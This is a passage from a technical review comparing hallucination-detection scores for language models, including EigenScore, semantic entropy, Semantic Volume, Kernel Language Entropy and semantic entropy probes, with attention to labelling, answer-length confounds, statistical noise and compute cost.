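Refusals may have helped EigenScore on NQ. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions, up from 139 without them, and all refusals count as wrong answers. If a model words its refusals to a question in different ways, EigenScore rises with the number of wordings, which counts as detecting an error. Semantic entropy stays low because it groups refusals with the same meaning. Llama's results on other datasets fit this explanation. EigenScore trails semantic entropy by only 0.8 points on SQuAD, where Llama refused 924 questions, but by 8.7 on TriviaQA, where it refused 95. Rescoring the answers without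 the refusals would test the explanation.

### Human verdicts on 200 answers

A judging model can be wrong too, so Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ questions, chosen to focus on cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The annotators agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.72, while ROUGE-L's was only 0.14.

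The paper does not give counts, but its percentages fit the following ones. People found 70 of the 200 answers wrong. The judge labeled 91 wrong, including 67 of those 70. ROUGE-L labeled 167 wrong, also including 67 of the 70, so it rejected 100 answers that people accepted. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and poor detection of errors, but the paper's table shows the reverse.

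Because the sample overrepresents disagreements, ROUGE-L does better than this on typical answers, but it still has a serious problem on the full datasets. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepts 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ, while the judge accepts 39.0%. ROUGE-L therefore rejects at least four in five of the answers the judge accepts. With examples, the two accept almost the same share of Llama's answers, 28.1% and 29.2%.

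The judge also makes mistakes. In the human check, it rejected 24 answers that people accepted. Such mistakes usually lower the AUROC of every good score, but they could explain a 7-point gap between two scores only if they favoured one of them.

### How answer length enters both the label and the score

ROUGE-L rejects so many correct answers because it penalises extra words. An answer that contains the whole reference passes the threshold of 0.3 only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more counts as wrong. In an example from the paper, the reference is "1813" and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." This is correct, but because it is twelve words long, its ROUGE-L is 2/13, or 0.15. In the paper's repetition experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's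 answers four times raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 85.2 to 96.4 on NQ, although the longer answers contained no new facts.

EigenScore also rises with length. Janiak and colleagues found that its Pearson correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so a linear fit to length would account for about 68% and 80% of the variance in EigenScore. Semantic entropy's correlations with length were 0.44 and 0.63.

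Length does not appear in EigenScore's formula, and each embedding comes from a single token. Longer answers probably score higher because they seldom repeat word for word. Suppose that at every position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Two samples then agree at any one position with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so one-token answers match 82% of the time and ten-token answers only 14%. Longer answers therefore produce more distinct strings, and each distinct string raises EigenScore by a nearly fixed amount, even though the model is just as certain of each token.

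Long correct answers thus tend to get both a high EigenScore and a "wrong" label from ROUGE-L, which inflates EigenScore's AUROC. Strict labels may have had the same effect in the 2024 study. Semantic entropy gains less from such labels because it tries to group the rewordings together. This explanation is an inference that fits the smaller gap between the labels when examples keep the answers short, but the paper doesn't test it directly by comparing the two scores among answers of equal length.

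It does include detectors that measure only length. The table compares their average AUROCs with those of the two scores on prompts without examples.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tested answer | 79.0 | 64.3 | 90.8 | 64.4 |
| Mean length of the ten samples | 78.0 | 68.0 | 86.4 | 64.5 |
| EigenScore | 76.3 | 68.6 | 81.7 | 65.6 |
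| Semantic entropy | 75.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 71.2 |

When ROUGE-L is used to label answers as right or wrong, the word count of a single answer detects hallucinations better than either score. Much of that advantage disappears with the judge's labels, but some remains, so wrong answers do tend to be longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others.

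In these tests, using the hidden states gained little over measuring the answers' length. Under the judge, EigenScore beats the mean length of the samples by only 0.6 and 1.1 points, while semantic entropy beats it by 8.0 and 6.7. With examples in the prompt, EigenScore leads the mean length by 2.5 points for Llama and trails it by 1.9 for Mistral.

Answer length probably distorts the results from Wang's group less. The answers they print are mostly a few words long, and they defend ROUGE-L for that reason, comparing it to marking a short-answer exam by keywords. They also argue that embedding similarity, the main label in the 2024 paper, is more likely to reject an answer because of an added modifier. They did not use a model to judge answers, so we don't know whether their near tie would hold if they had.

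### Larger and newer models in 2026

The benchmark by Li and colleagues, which uses GPT-4o-mini labels, draws five samples per question at temperature 1. For methods that read hidden states, it averages the embeddings of all the answer's tokens by default instead of using only the last token's. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose a trained detector meant to work on models it has not seen, and they include the three sampling scores as baselines. They label each answer by whether it agrees in meaning with the reference, and they count refusals as truthful.

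Each cell below gives the AUROCs of EigenScore, semantic entropy and lexical similarity, in that order. The first column of results averages over eight question-answering datasets, and the second over seven datasets that also cover mathematics, programming and software tool use.

| Model | Li and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.5 / 66.0 / 71.0 | 67.6 / 69.7 / 66.1 |
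| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 / 62.5 / 65.7 | 68.8 / 70.6 / 66.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4 / 59.0 / 59.5 | 68.5 / 69.5 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.8 / 58.7 / 60.9 | 68.9 / 69.3 / 66.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | – | 68.2 / 69.2 / 66.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | – | 68.3 / 69.5 / 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | 69.7 / 71.2 / 67.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | 70.2 / 72.1 / 68.5 |

In the second column, semantic entropy beats EigenScore for all eight models, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, and EigenScore beats lexical similarity by 1.6 to 2.6 points. However, lexical similarity beats EigenScore for six of the eight models on TriviaQA, and again for six of the eight on CoQA. The TriviaQA result agrees with the 2024 results, but on CoQA Chen and colleagues had found a clear advantage for EigenScore.

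The methods rank differently in the first column. Lexical similarity, the simplest of the three, beats EigenScore for all four models, while semantic entropy and EigenScore each beat the other for two. Li and colleagues also report results for seven other kinds of task, including summarisation, mathematics and programming. Across all eight kinds of task and four models, lexical similarity beats EigenScore in 25 of 32 cases. EigenScore does best against lexical similarity on programming, where it wins for three of the four models.

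The results of the two papers, which share four authors, differ most on mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B, Deng and colleagues report 72.6 for semantic entropy and 70.7 for EigenScore on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For the same model, the scores in Li's benchmark, averaged over GSM8K and a similar dataset, are 50.9 for semantic entropy, which is close to chance, and 72.1 for EigenScore.

One possible cause is the step that groups answers by meaning. The benchmark has models write out their reasoning, and an entailment model built to compare short statements may fail on whole worked solutions. If it puts every solution in its own group, or all of them in the same one, semantic entropy is constant and cannot rank anything. EigenScore has no grouping step, but neither does lexical similarity, which beats EigenScore on mathematics for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

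### Margins of error and gaps in coverage

None of the main result tables in these four papers includes margins of error. An AUROC near 70 on the 3,610 NQ questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, by the same formula as for the 2024 results. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is probably below 1.3 points.

By this standard, semantic entropy's leads of 5.3 to 9.8 points under the judge's labels, without examples in the prompt, are far too large to be chance. Three of EigenScore's leads under ROUGE-L labels are also too large to be chance, the 3.8 and 3.7 points on NQ and the 4.9 points on TriviaQA with Mistral. The answers are the same in both cases, so which method leads depends on the labels. The averages from Wang's group differ by 0.3 points or less, which is well within the noise. In the 2026 work by Deng and colleagues, semantic entropy leads by a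 small margin for all eight models. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, though the eight results share their questions and are not independent.

The formula accounts only for random variation in the questions and answers a study uses. It leaves out differences in prompts, handling of refusals and the code for each score, and the 21-point gap on mathematics shows that these can matter far more. A lead of one or two points in one paper could disappear when another group repeats the work.

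The four papers cover only open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Just one study compared word-overlap and judged labels on the same answers. It used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all its questions called for short factual answers. The effect of the choice of label on EigenScore is still untested for the 35- and 70-billion-parameter models and for long answers.

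## Experiments that change the embedding or the measure of spread

EigenScore and semantic entropy differ in both how they represent answers and how they measure the answers' spread, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Several later scores keep the sampled answers and replace the embedding, the measure of spread or both. Most get their embeddings from a sentence encoder, a separate model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, so they can work with models whose hidden states the user cannot read.

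### A log-determinant without hidden states

*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the *OpenHalDet* benchmark) computes the log-determinant from sentence-encoder embeddings instead of hidden states. The method samples 20 answers at temperature 1 and embeds each with a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder. It scales each vector to length 1, then reduces the vectors from 1,536 dimensions to 20 by projecting them onto their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The score is log det(VᵀV + αI), where the columns of V are the projected vectors and α is 10⁻¹⁰. This is close to EigenScore's formula, but the paper neither cites EigenScore nor tests against it.

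The projection may change the score only by subtracting the mean answer vector, which standard software does before projecting. The pseudocode computes the projection separately for each question, and 20 vectors span at most 20 dimensions, so keeping 20 components discards nothing. Li and colleagues found that projection helped, but that the score also beat the other methods without it.

They tested the score on 5,000 questions per dataset, half of them answered wrongly. The table gives the AUROCs.

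| Model and questions | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy | Semantic Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | 73.3 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD | 62.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.7 | 73.2 | 79.7 |

Semantic Volume beats semantic entropy by 3.9 to 6.5 points, margins too large to be chance. With the 8B model, though, lexical similarity scores within a point of Semantic Volume.

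An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L with the reference was at least 0.3. This kind of label favoured EigenScore in the study by Janiak and colleagues, but it may have biased the results less here. In the AAAI conference version, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that human checks agreed with the label on 95.1% of 1,000 random examples.

The tiny α makes Semantic Volume depend even more than EigenScore does on the number of distinct strings. Without the projection, 20 identical answers score −434.5 in natural logarithms. Replacing one with an unrelated answer, whose embedding is 60 degrees from the others, raises the score by 22.7. Replacing it instead with a rewording, 20 degrees away, still raises the score by 20.8. Changing nine more answers to match the new one, which gives an even split, adds only 1.7.

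α matters when answers repeat. Li and colleagues call it negligible because it is tiny beside the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, and they report that exact repetition is rare. But for two of the three low-scoring questions they print, all five displayed samples are the same word ("Spain" for one, "Italy" for the other). On trivia questions, the score may therefore work mainly by counting distinct strings. They did not test a plain count, which would have shown how much the encoder contributes.

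### Ambiguous questions

Li and colleagues also use the score to find questions that need clarifying. They have Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite a question 20 times, adding specific context each time, and measure the spread of the rewritten questions. For "What is the cure for Cured?", the rewrites referred to a rare genetic disorder, a horror film and a video game. A question about who plays Harry in *The Amazing Spider-Man 2* produced nearly identical rewrites.

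On CLAMBER, a set of 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, Semantic Volume classified 58.0% correctly and semantic entropy 50.2%. On 5,000 questions from AmbigQA, the figures were 55.7% and 51.4%. Guessing would get 50%.

The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of ambiguous questions a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Semantic Volume scores 69.1 and 67.6, the highest in both tests, but calling every question ambiguous would score 66.7 on a balanced set. Semantic Volume's accuracy and F1 on CLAMBER imply that it flagged about 94% of the ambiguous questions and 78% of the clear ones. It does better than semantic entropy at this task, but a user would see many false alarms.

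### Whether semantic entropy is a special case

Li and colleagues claim that semantic entropy "emerges as a special case" of their score. Their four-step argument starts by assuming that the embeddings of a question's answers follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance C.

1. In high dimensions, the vectors all have nearly the same length, about √(tr C), where the trace tr C is the total variance. Scaling them to length 1 therefore divides them all by about the same number.
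2. The Gram matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the large matrix of products between coordinates.
3. With enough answers, that large matrix, divided by the number of answers, approaches C plus a term for the mean. Its log-determinant then differs from log det C by what the proof treats as a constant.
4. The differential entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log det C plus a constant, so a threshold on the score and a threshold on the entropy would flag the same questions.

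They then argue in prose that their score is more general than semantic entropy because it also includes differences within groups of answers, which semantic entropy ignores, and not just differences between groups.

The proof fails because quantities it treats as constant vary between questions. Each question has its own C, so the divisor in step 1 varies too. Suppose the answers to one question spread twice as far in every direction. If the mean is negligible, as step 1 assumes, scaling to length 1 removes the change and the score stays the same, but the entropy rises by d ln 2, where d is the number of dimensions. Step 3 also needs many more answers than dimensions, but the experiments used 20 answers with 10 or 20 dimensions.

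The Gaussian assumption is as doubtful here as it was for EigenScore, although 71.4% of the sets of answers looked close to Gaussian in the paper's own test.

Even a valid proof would connect the score only to differential entropy. Showing that semantic entropy is a special case would require an embedding for which the formula gives semantic entropy, and the paper doesn't specify one. With the most natural candidate, the log-determinant behaves differently from semantic entropy.

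### Another function of the same eigenvalues

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) works out the eigenvalues for an ideal encoder, which gives answers with the same meaning the same unit vector and answers with different meanings perpendicular ones. If the answers are sorted by meaning, their Gram matrix has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block of nᵢ answers has one non-zero eigenvalue. It equals nᵢ, because multiplying the block by a vector of ones gives nᵢ times that vector. The non-zero eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore the numbers of answers with each meaning.

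Dividing by K turns them into the shares nᵢ/K, and their entropy is

−Σ (nᵢ/K) ln(nᵢ/K)

This is exactly the semantic entropy computed from counts. The log-determinant of the same matrix, with m groups and a small α, is instead

Σ log nᵢ + (K − m) log α

The table applies both formulas to ten answers, with α = 0.001 and EigenScore's base-10 average.

| Answers per meaning | Entropy of the eigenvalues (nats) | Log-determinant score |
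|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2.60 |
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | −2.30 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.639 | −2.01 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | −2.26 |

The two columns rank the last two rows in opposite orders. No rescaling of the log-determinant can make the rankings agree, so semantic entropy is not a special case of the log-determinant, even with a perfect encoder.

The log-determinant and the entropy of the eigenvalues also respond differently when an imperfect encoder separates answers with the same meaning. In LLaMA-7B, "substitute" and "a substitute" were about 23 degrees apart. If ten answers split seven to three between unit vectors at that angle, the log-determinant score rises from −2.60 to −2.35. If the two answers were unrelated and perpendicular, it would rise to −2.27, so adding an article has three-quarters of the effect of a new meaning. The entropy is 0.146 for the rewording, about a quarter of the 0.611 for unrelated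 answers, because entropy gives little weight to the small eigenvalues that the logarithm magnifies.

Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds on this second function. As Hoche and colleagues describe it, the method links the answers in a graph based on an entailment model's comparisons, then converts the graph into a K by K table of similarities, called a kernel. They test a heat kernel, in which the similarity of two answers corresponds to how much heat would flow between them along the links in a fixed time. The score is the entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one.

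If the kernel contains only ones within groups and zeros between them, the result equals the semantic entropy computed from group counts. Intermediate similarities give intermediate scores, which suits pairs such as "Olympia" and "Greece". With five answers of each and a similarity of 0.5 between the two, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.562. Semantic entropy would be 0 if the two were grouped together and 0.693 if they were kept separate.

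### Grouping by similarity instead of entailment

*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) changes the grouping step but keeps the entropy formula nearly the same. It embeds each answer together with its question and keeps merging groups as long as their average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. In the paper's example, an entailment model separates "The answer is Saturn" from "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" because only the second entails the first, while SINdex puts both in one group.

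They then multiply each group's share of the answers by the average similarity within the group before computing the entropy. Because of the 0.95 cut-off, this weighting changes the entropy by less than 0.07 nats, compared with the 0.325 nats added when one answer in ten falls into a different group from the other nine. The weighting mainly breaks ties between questions whose answers all fall into one group. Any other difference from counted semantic entropy comes from the grouping.

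The table gives AUROCs with ten samples per question, for semantic entropy and then for SINdex.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | SQuAD | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 76.3 → 82.1 | 73.9 → 83.3 | 76.4 → 82.7 | 87.0 → 94.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 80.3 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 76.1 | 75.4 → 84.6 | 88.1 → 93.9 |

SINdex leads in all eight cases, but each dataset has only 400 questions, so an AUROC of 80 has a standard error of about two points. The labels are a larger concern, because Abdaljalil and colleagues accept an answer only if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the reference's. The label and the score therefore both tend to penalise varied wording, as exact matching and EigenScore did in the 2024 study. Abdaljalil and colleagues also chose their cut-off for grouping answers, again 0.95, after comparing AUROCs on the four datasets. The gains may be smaller if a model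 judges the answers and the grouping cut-off is fixed in advance.

### Kernel Language Entropy against EigenScore

Hoche and colleagues most recently compared Kernel Language Entropy directly with EigenScore, using four vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four datasets contain open questions about images, and two require naming what an image shows. For each input, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged every answer, and the majority verdict became the input's label. This label suits scores that give one number per question better than a verdict on a single answer would.

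| Score | Average AUROC | Source of the comparison between answers |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 71.6 | hidden states |
| EigenScore with cosine similarities | 74.6 | hidden states |
| Semantic entropy | 75.5 | entailment model |
| Counted semantic entropy | 75.7 | entailment model |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 76.5 | entailment model |
| Semantic Gaussian process | 78.8 | sentence encoder, plus labelled examples |

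Kernel Language Entropy beats EigenScore for all four models, by 2.1 to 10.8 points. Its average lead of 4.9 points hardly changes with two other judging models (4.8 and 4.5). But the two methods use different sources for the similarities and different functions of the eigenvalues, so these results don't show how much each difference contributes to the lead.

Two rows show the effect of a smaller change. The second version of EigenScore keeps the hidden states and the log-determinant but compares answers by cosine similarity, which removes differences in vector length. This raises the average by 3.0 points and improves every model, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. One likely reason is that with unit vectors, the effect of α no longer depends on the length of the embeddings.

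Kernel Language Entropy replaces the strict groups of counted semantic entropy with graded similarities from the same kind of entailment model. This change adds 0.8 points on average, but the effect ranges from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 3.0, depending on the model. In a separate test on text, it ranged from a loss of 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems to a gain of 16.1 for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA.

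### Learning from the eigenvalues

Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty, the method Hoche and colleagues propose, has the highest figure in the table. They embed the 20 answers with a small sentence encoder and compute the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. They then give the sorted eigenvalues to a Gaussian process classifier instead of adding up their logarithms. The classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples and assigns similar probabilities of being correct to similar lists of eigenvalues. It can learn, for instance, that one large eigenvalue with several tiny ones usually means a correct answer in varied wording.

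The classifier beats Kernel Language Entropy by 2.3 points on average, but unlike the other five scores, it is trained on up to 10,000 labelled examples from the same task. It needs far fewer than that. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, its AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 85.8 with the full training set and 85.1 with 200 examples, compared with 83.4 for Kernel Language Entropy. A version trained on examples pooled from several models and datasets averaged only 76.6, about the same as Kernel Language Entropy, so most of the classifier's lead seems to depend on training for the particular model and task.

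Its results suggest that the list of eigenvalues contains information that the sum of their logarithms loses. But the classifier differs from EigenScore in the embedding, the function and the use of labels, and Hoche and colleagues do not report the log-determinant of the same sentence-encoder embeddings.

### Whether hidden states are necessary

Hoche and colleagues directly compared embeddings from a sentence encoder with the model's hidden states. For each of 100 questions, they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write ten versions of one answer and five of a different one. An ideal encoder would give two non-zero eigenvalues, 10 and 5. The sentence encoder gave 8.41 and 3.96 on average, and the hidden states gave 11.73 and 1.85 at the layer closest to the ideal. They conclude that the sentence encoder better captures how the answers divide by meaning.

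The hidden states do make the two answers look too much alike, but they also respond less to wording. For unit vectors the 15 eigenvalues sum to 15. After the first two, 2.63 is left for differences in wording with the sentence encoder and 1.42 with the hidden states. That is 66% of the second eigenvalue with the encoder and 77% with the hidden states, so the encoder's advantage is modest. With either embedding, the 13 remaining eigenvalues average more than 0.1, over a hundred times EigenScore's α, so the log-determinant would count most of the rewordings as new answers.

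Changing only the measure of spread may not be enough either. Janiak and colleagues tested a version of effective rank based on the entropy of the eigenvalues. It did worse than EigenScore under judged labels, but that could be because it used the final layer.

None of these experiments shows that detection is worse without hidden states. Scores computed only from the text of the answers matched or beat EigenScore on the vision-language models, and Semantic Volume beat semantic entropy without internal access. To test whether hidden states help, one could compute both the log-determinant and the entropy of the eigenvalues on the same set of answers with judged labels, first from hidden states and then from a sentence encoder, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Comparing the four AUROCs would separate the effect of the embedding from that of the function. A fifth AUROC, from a count of distinct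 strings, would show how much either contributes beyond the samples themselves.

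## What the extra samples cost

To compute EigenScore, the user generates K answers, reads one hidden state from each, and calculates the log-determinant. Generating the answers takes nearly all of the compute, and lexical similarity and semantic entropy need the same answers. Using hidden states also means the user doesn't need a second model to compare answers, regardless of how much the hidden states contribute to accuracy.

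### Where the time goes

Chen and colleagues timed their method on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B with ten samples per question. Feature clipping and scoring together took 0.06 seconds. The method's total time was similar to that of lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy.

Computing the score for ten answers takes less than a ten-thousandth of the work that a model with 7 billion parameters does to generate one token. The Gram matrix consists of 100 inner products of vectors with 4,096 numbers each, which take about 410,000 multiplications, and finding its ten eigenvalues takes a few thousand more. The model performs about 7 billion multiplications per token.

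Reading the hidden states also takes little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway to choose the next token. The program only has to keep ten vectors, about 80 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Programs built to serve models quickly can be a bigger obstacle, because they often return only text and token probabilities. A user may then need a slower program to get the hidden states.

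Wang and colleagues later measured the average time per question across their three models and four datasets, on a virtual GPU with 48 GB of memory. EigenScore took 9.5 seconds, about as long as generating the answers without any detection. Length-normalised entropy took 9.6 seconds and semantic entropy took 11.7.

### Why ten samples can cost less than ten runs

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) say that sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Chen and colleagues note that the time does not grow in proportion to the number of samples. Both can be right, depending on how long the answers are and how busy the processor is.

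All ten samples share the same prompt, so the program can save computation by running the model over it once, storing the intermediate results, and starting every answer from there. The table shows how many tokens the model processes in two invented cases.

| Case | One answer | Ten separate runs | Ten answers sharing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token prompt, 5-token answers | 505 | 5,050 | 550 |
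| 50-token prompt, 500-token answers | 550 | 5,500 | 5,050 |

Ten samples require only 9% more tokens than one when the passage is long and the answers are short, but nine times as many when the question is short and the answers are long, since sharing the prompt then saves few tokens.

Generating the answers in a batch also saves time. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, and the processor must read all of it from memory for each new token. If it generates ten answers together, one read is enough to add a token to each. Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding a token to each of ten short answers takes little longer than adding a token to one.

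Long answers weaken this saving too. Each answer has its own stored intermediate results, which the processor must also read at every step. In LLaMA-7B these take up about half a megabyte per token. Ten answers of 5 tokens add 26 MB to what the processor reads at each step, but ten answers of 1,000 tokens add about 5 GB, more than a third of the size of the model. The batch also finishes only when its longest answer does.

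A small change in the prompt can make answers much longer. When Kossen and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence instead of the shortest possible answer, the number of generated tokens rose about sixfold.

Batching helps most when the processor would otherwise be idle. A company with many users already fills its batches with their requests, so nine extra samples take places that nine other requests could have used. Ten long answers then cost the company nearly ten times as much as one, even if the user waits only slightly longer.

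### How many samples are enough

Researchers typically draw five or ten samples, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). Chen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 samples with LLaMA-7B on NQ. Performance rose up to about 15 samples and then levelled off. Length-normalised entropy was less sensitive to the number of samples than EigenScore and lexical similarity were, presumably because it averages a figure from each answer instead of comparing answers with each other.

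The EigenScore paper recommends 20 samples as the best balance between performance and computation, although its main experiments use 10. If performance levels off at 15, using 20 requires generating a third more answers for little benefit.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that doubling the number of samples from 10 to 20 raises AUROC by about one point. The table gives AUROCs for 10, 15 and 20 samples, averaged over their four datasets.

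| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 76.2 / 77.8 / 78.1 | 75.9 / 77.3 / 77.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 75.2 / 75.7 / 75.3 | 75.0 / 75.2 / 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1 / 77.4 / 78.4 | 77.4 / 77.6 / 78.8 |

Going from 10 to 20 samples raises EigenScore by 0.2 to 1.9 points and semantic entropy by 0.6 to 1.9, so neither method benefits more from the extra samples. Results on individual datasets are noisier. On SQuAD with Mistral, EigenScore drops from 71.2 to 68.7 at 15 samples, then rises to 73.7 at 20.

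Changing the number of samples also shifts the scale of EigenScore. When every sampled answer is "electors", the score is −2.32 with five samples, −2.63 with ten and −2.80 with twenty, so a threshold chosen for ten samples doesn't carry over to a different number.

The Bayesian method for estimating semantic entropy in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer generated answers, on average, for the same performance. That would cut ten samples to about six and save far more time than any speedup in computing EigenScore from the same answers.

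### What the entailment model adds

Semantic entropy also requires grouping the answers by meaning, which means using an entailment model to check pairs of answers in both directions. In the usual procedure, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes it, the program compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group. If there are ten answers and they all agree, this takes nine comparisons, or 18 checks. If all ten differ in meaning, the program compares all 45 pairs, which takes the maximum of 90 checks if it always checks both directions.

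Identical strings need no check. The ten samples about American independence contained only three distinct strings, so merging duplicates first would leave at most six checks.

In Wang and colleagues' timings, semantic entropy took 2.2 seconds (23%) longer than EigenScore. Semantic entropy needed at most 90 checks, so the extra time comes to at least 24 milliseconds per check, which is slow enough to suggest that the program ran them one at a time. Running them in a batch would probably narrow the gap.

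Chen and colleagues report a much larger saving. They found EigenScore about ten times as efficient as methods that use another large model to compare answers, such as SelfCheckGPT, but this figure doesn't apply to semantic entropy as Wang's group ran it. The saving could be larger for long answers, because Kossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment for those, so each check required a call to a commercial language model.

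EigenScore requires the model's hidden states. Chen and colleagues call this requirement a critical limitation because it rules out closed models. Semantic entropy can be estimated by counting how many samples share each meaning. Li and colleagues' code for the *OpenHalDet* benchmark does this when token probabilities are missing, giving every sample equal weight. Someone using a closed model can therefore compute lexical similarity, count-based semantic entropy or a log-determinant from an external encoder, but not EigenScore.

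For a user with access, dropping the entailment model cuts running time by about a fifth in Wang's setup. That is a modest saving, given that semantic entropy performs better when a judging model labels the answers.

### A faster approximation of a cheap step

*Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) introduces Efficient EigenScore, which is meant to make the scoring itself faster. The paper's main proposal is Sensitivity Dropout, a training method that temporarily switches off the hidden-state coordinates that fluctuate most from one stage of training to the next. This method uses a score like EigenScore to decide when to stop training, so the score must be computed repeatedly.

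They assume that finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, where n is the length of a hidden state. That applies to the large matrix of products between coordinates, and gives about 69 billion operations for n = 4,096. EigenScore instead uses a 10 by 10 Gram matrix, for which the same calculation gives 1,000.

Efficient EigenScore avoids computing eigenvalues by replacing the logarithm with a sum of polynomials:

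log λ ≈ Σₘ cₘ Tₘ(λ), where T₀(λ) = 1, T₁(λ) = λ and Tₘ₊₁(λ) = 2λTₘ(λ) − Tₘ₋₁(λ)

The polynomials Tₘ are the Chebyshev polynomials, and their coefficients cₘ are the same for every question. The sum of a polynomial over the eigenvalues of a matrix C equals the trace of that polynomial applied to C. The program estimates this trace by averaging zᵀTₘ(C)z over random vectors z. Since C = EᵀE, where the columns of E are the answer embeddings, the program only needs to multiply vectors by E or Eᵀ and never has to build C.

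For ten answers, the polynomial approximation takes more work than the exact calculation. Multiplying a vector by E and then by E's transpose takes about 82,000 multiplications. With 20 polynomial terms, the number used in the timing test, a single random vector requires 1.6 million multiplications, four times as many as building the whole Gram matrix.

Their speed-up comes from tests on much larger matrices. At 100 million entries, the approximation took about 4 seconds and EigenScore about 7, but a matrix of ten embeddings with 4,096 numbers each has only 40,960 entries. In a training run with Pythia 1B, a small open model, the approximation took 4 minutes in total and EigenScore about 8. Halving the 0.06 seconds that Chen and colleagues measured would save a user 0.03 seconds per question.

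The approximation also measures something different from EigenScore. Its values lie between −1 and 1, and Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say it can be seen as a separate metric. Their algorithm subtracts the mean embedding from each answer's embedding, which EigenScore does not do, and then rescales the matrix so its largest singular value is 1.

The rescaling discards much of what EigenScore measures when answers are short. If the ten samples contain only two distinct strings, subtracting the mean leaves all ten vectors on one line, and the rescaling sets the only non-zero eigenvalue to 1. Apart from random error in the estimate, the result is then the same whether the two strings are "substitute" and "a substitute" or the names of two different singers, and whether the samples split 9 to 1 or 5 to 5. If all ten answers are identical, the algorithm as printed divides zero by zero.

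Mohammadzadeh and colleagues support the approximation by showing that its curve over training has nearly the same shape as EigenScore's. That may be enough to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show that the approximation scores wrong answers higher than right ones.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

The larger saving would come from not sampling at all. Kossen and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier that reads one hidden state, to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, the model writes one main answer and ten samples at temperature 1, and the usual grouping gives the semantic entropy. They choose a cut-off that makes the entropies on each side as similar to each other as possible, then fit a logistic regression:

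P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a learned number. Training uses ten samples per question but no reference answers. After training, each prediction requires only one inner product.

The probe can read the hidden state at the end of the answer or at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Reading it at the end of the question works slightly less well but would let a system decline a question without generating an answer. Across models and datasets, probes reading the end of a short answer predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 70 and 95. Some of the highest figures, for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, are probably due to the probe recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

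Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not just to the type of question by giving Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages.

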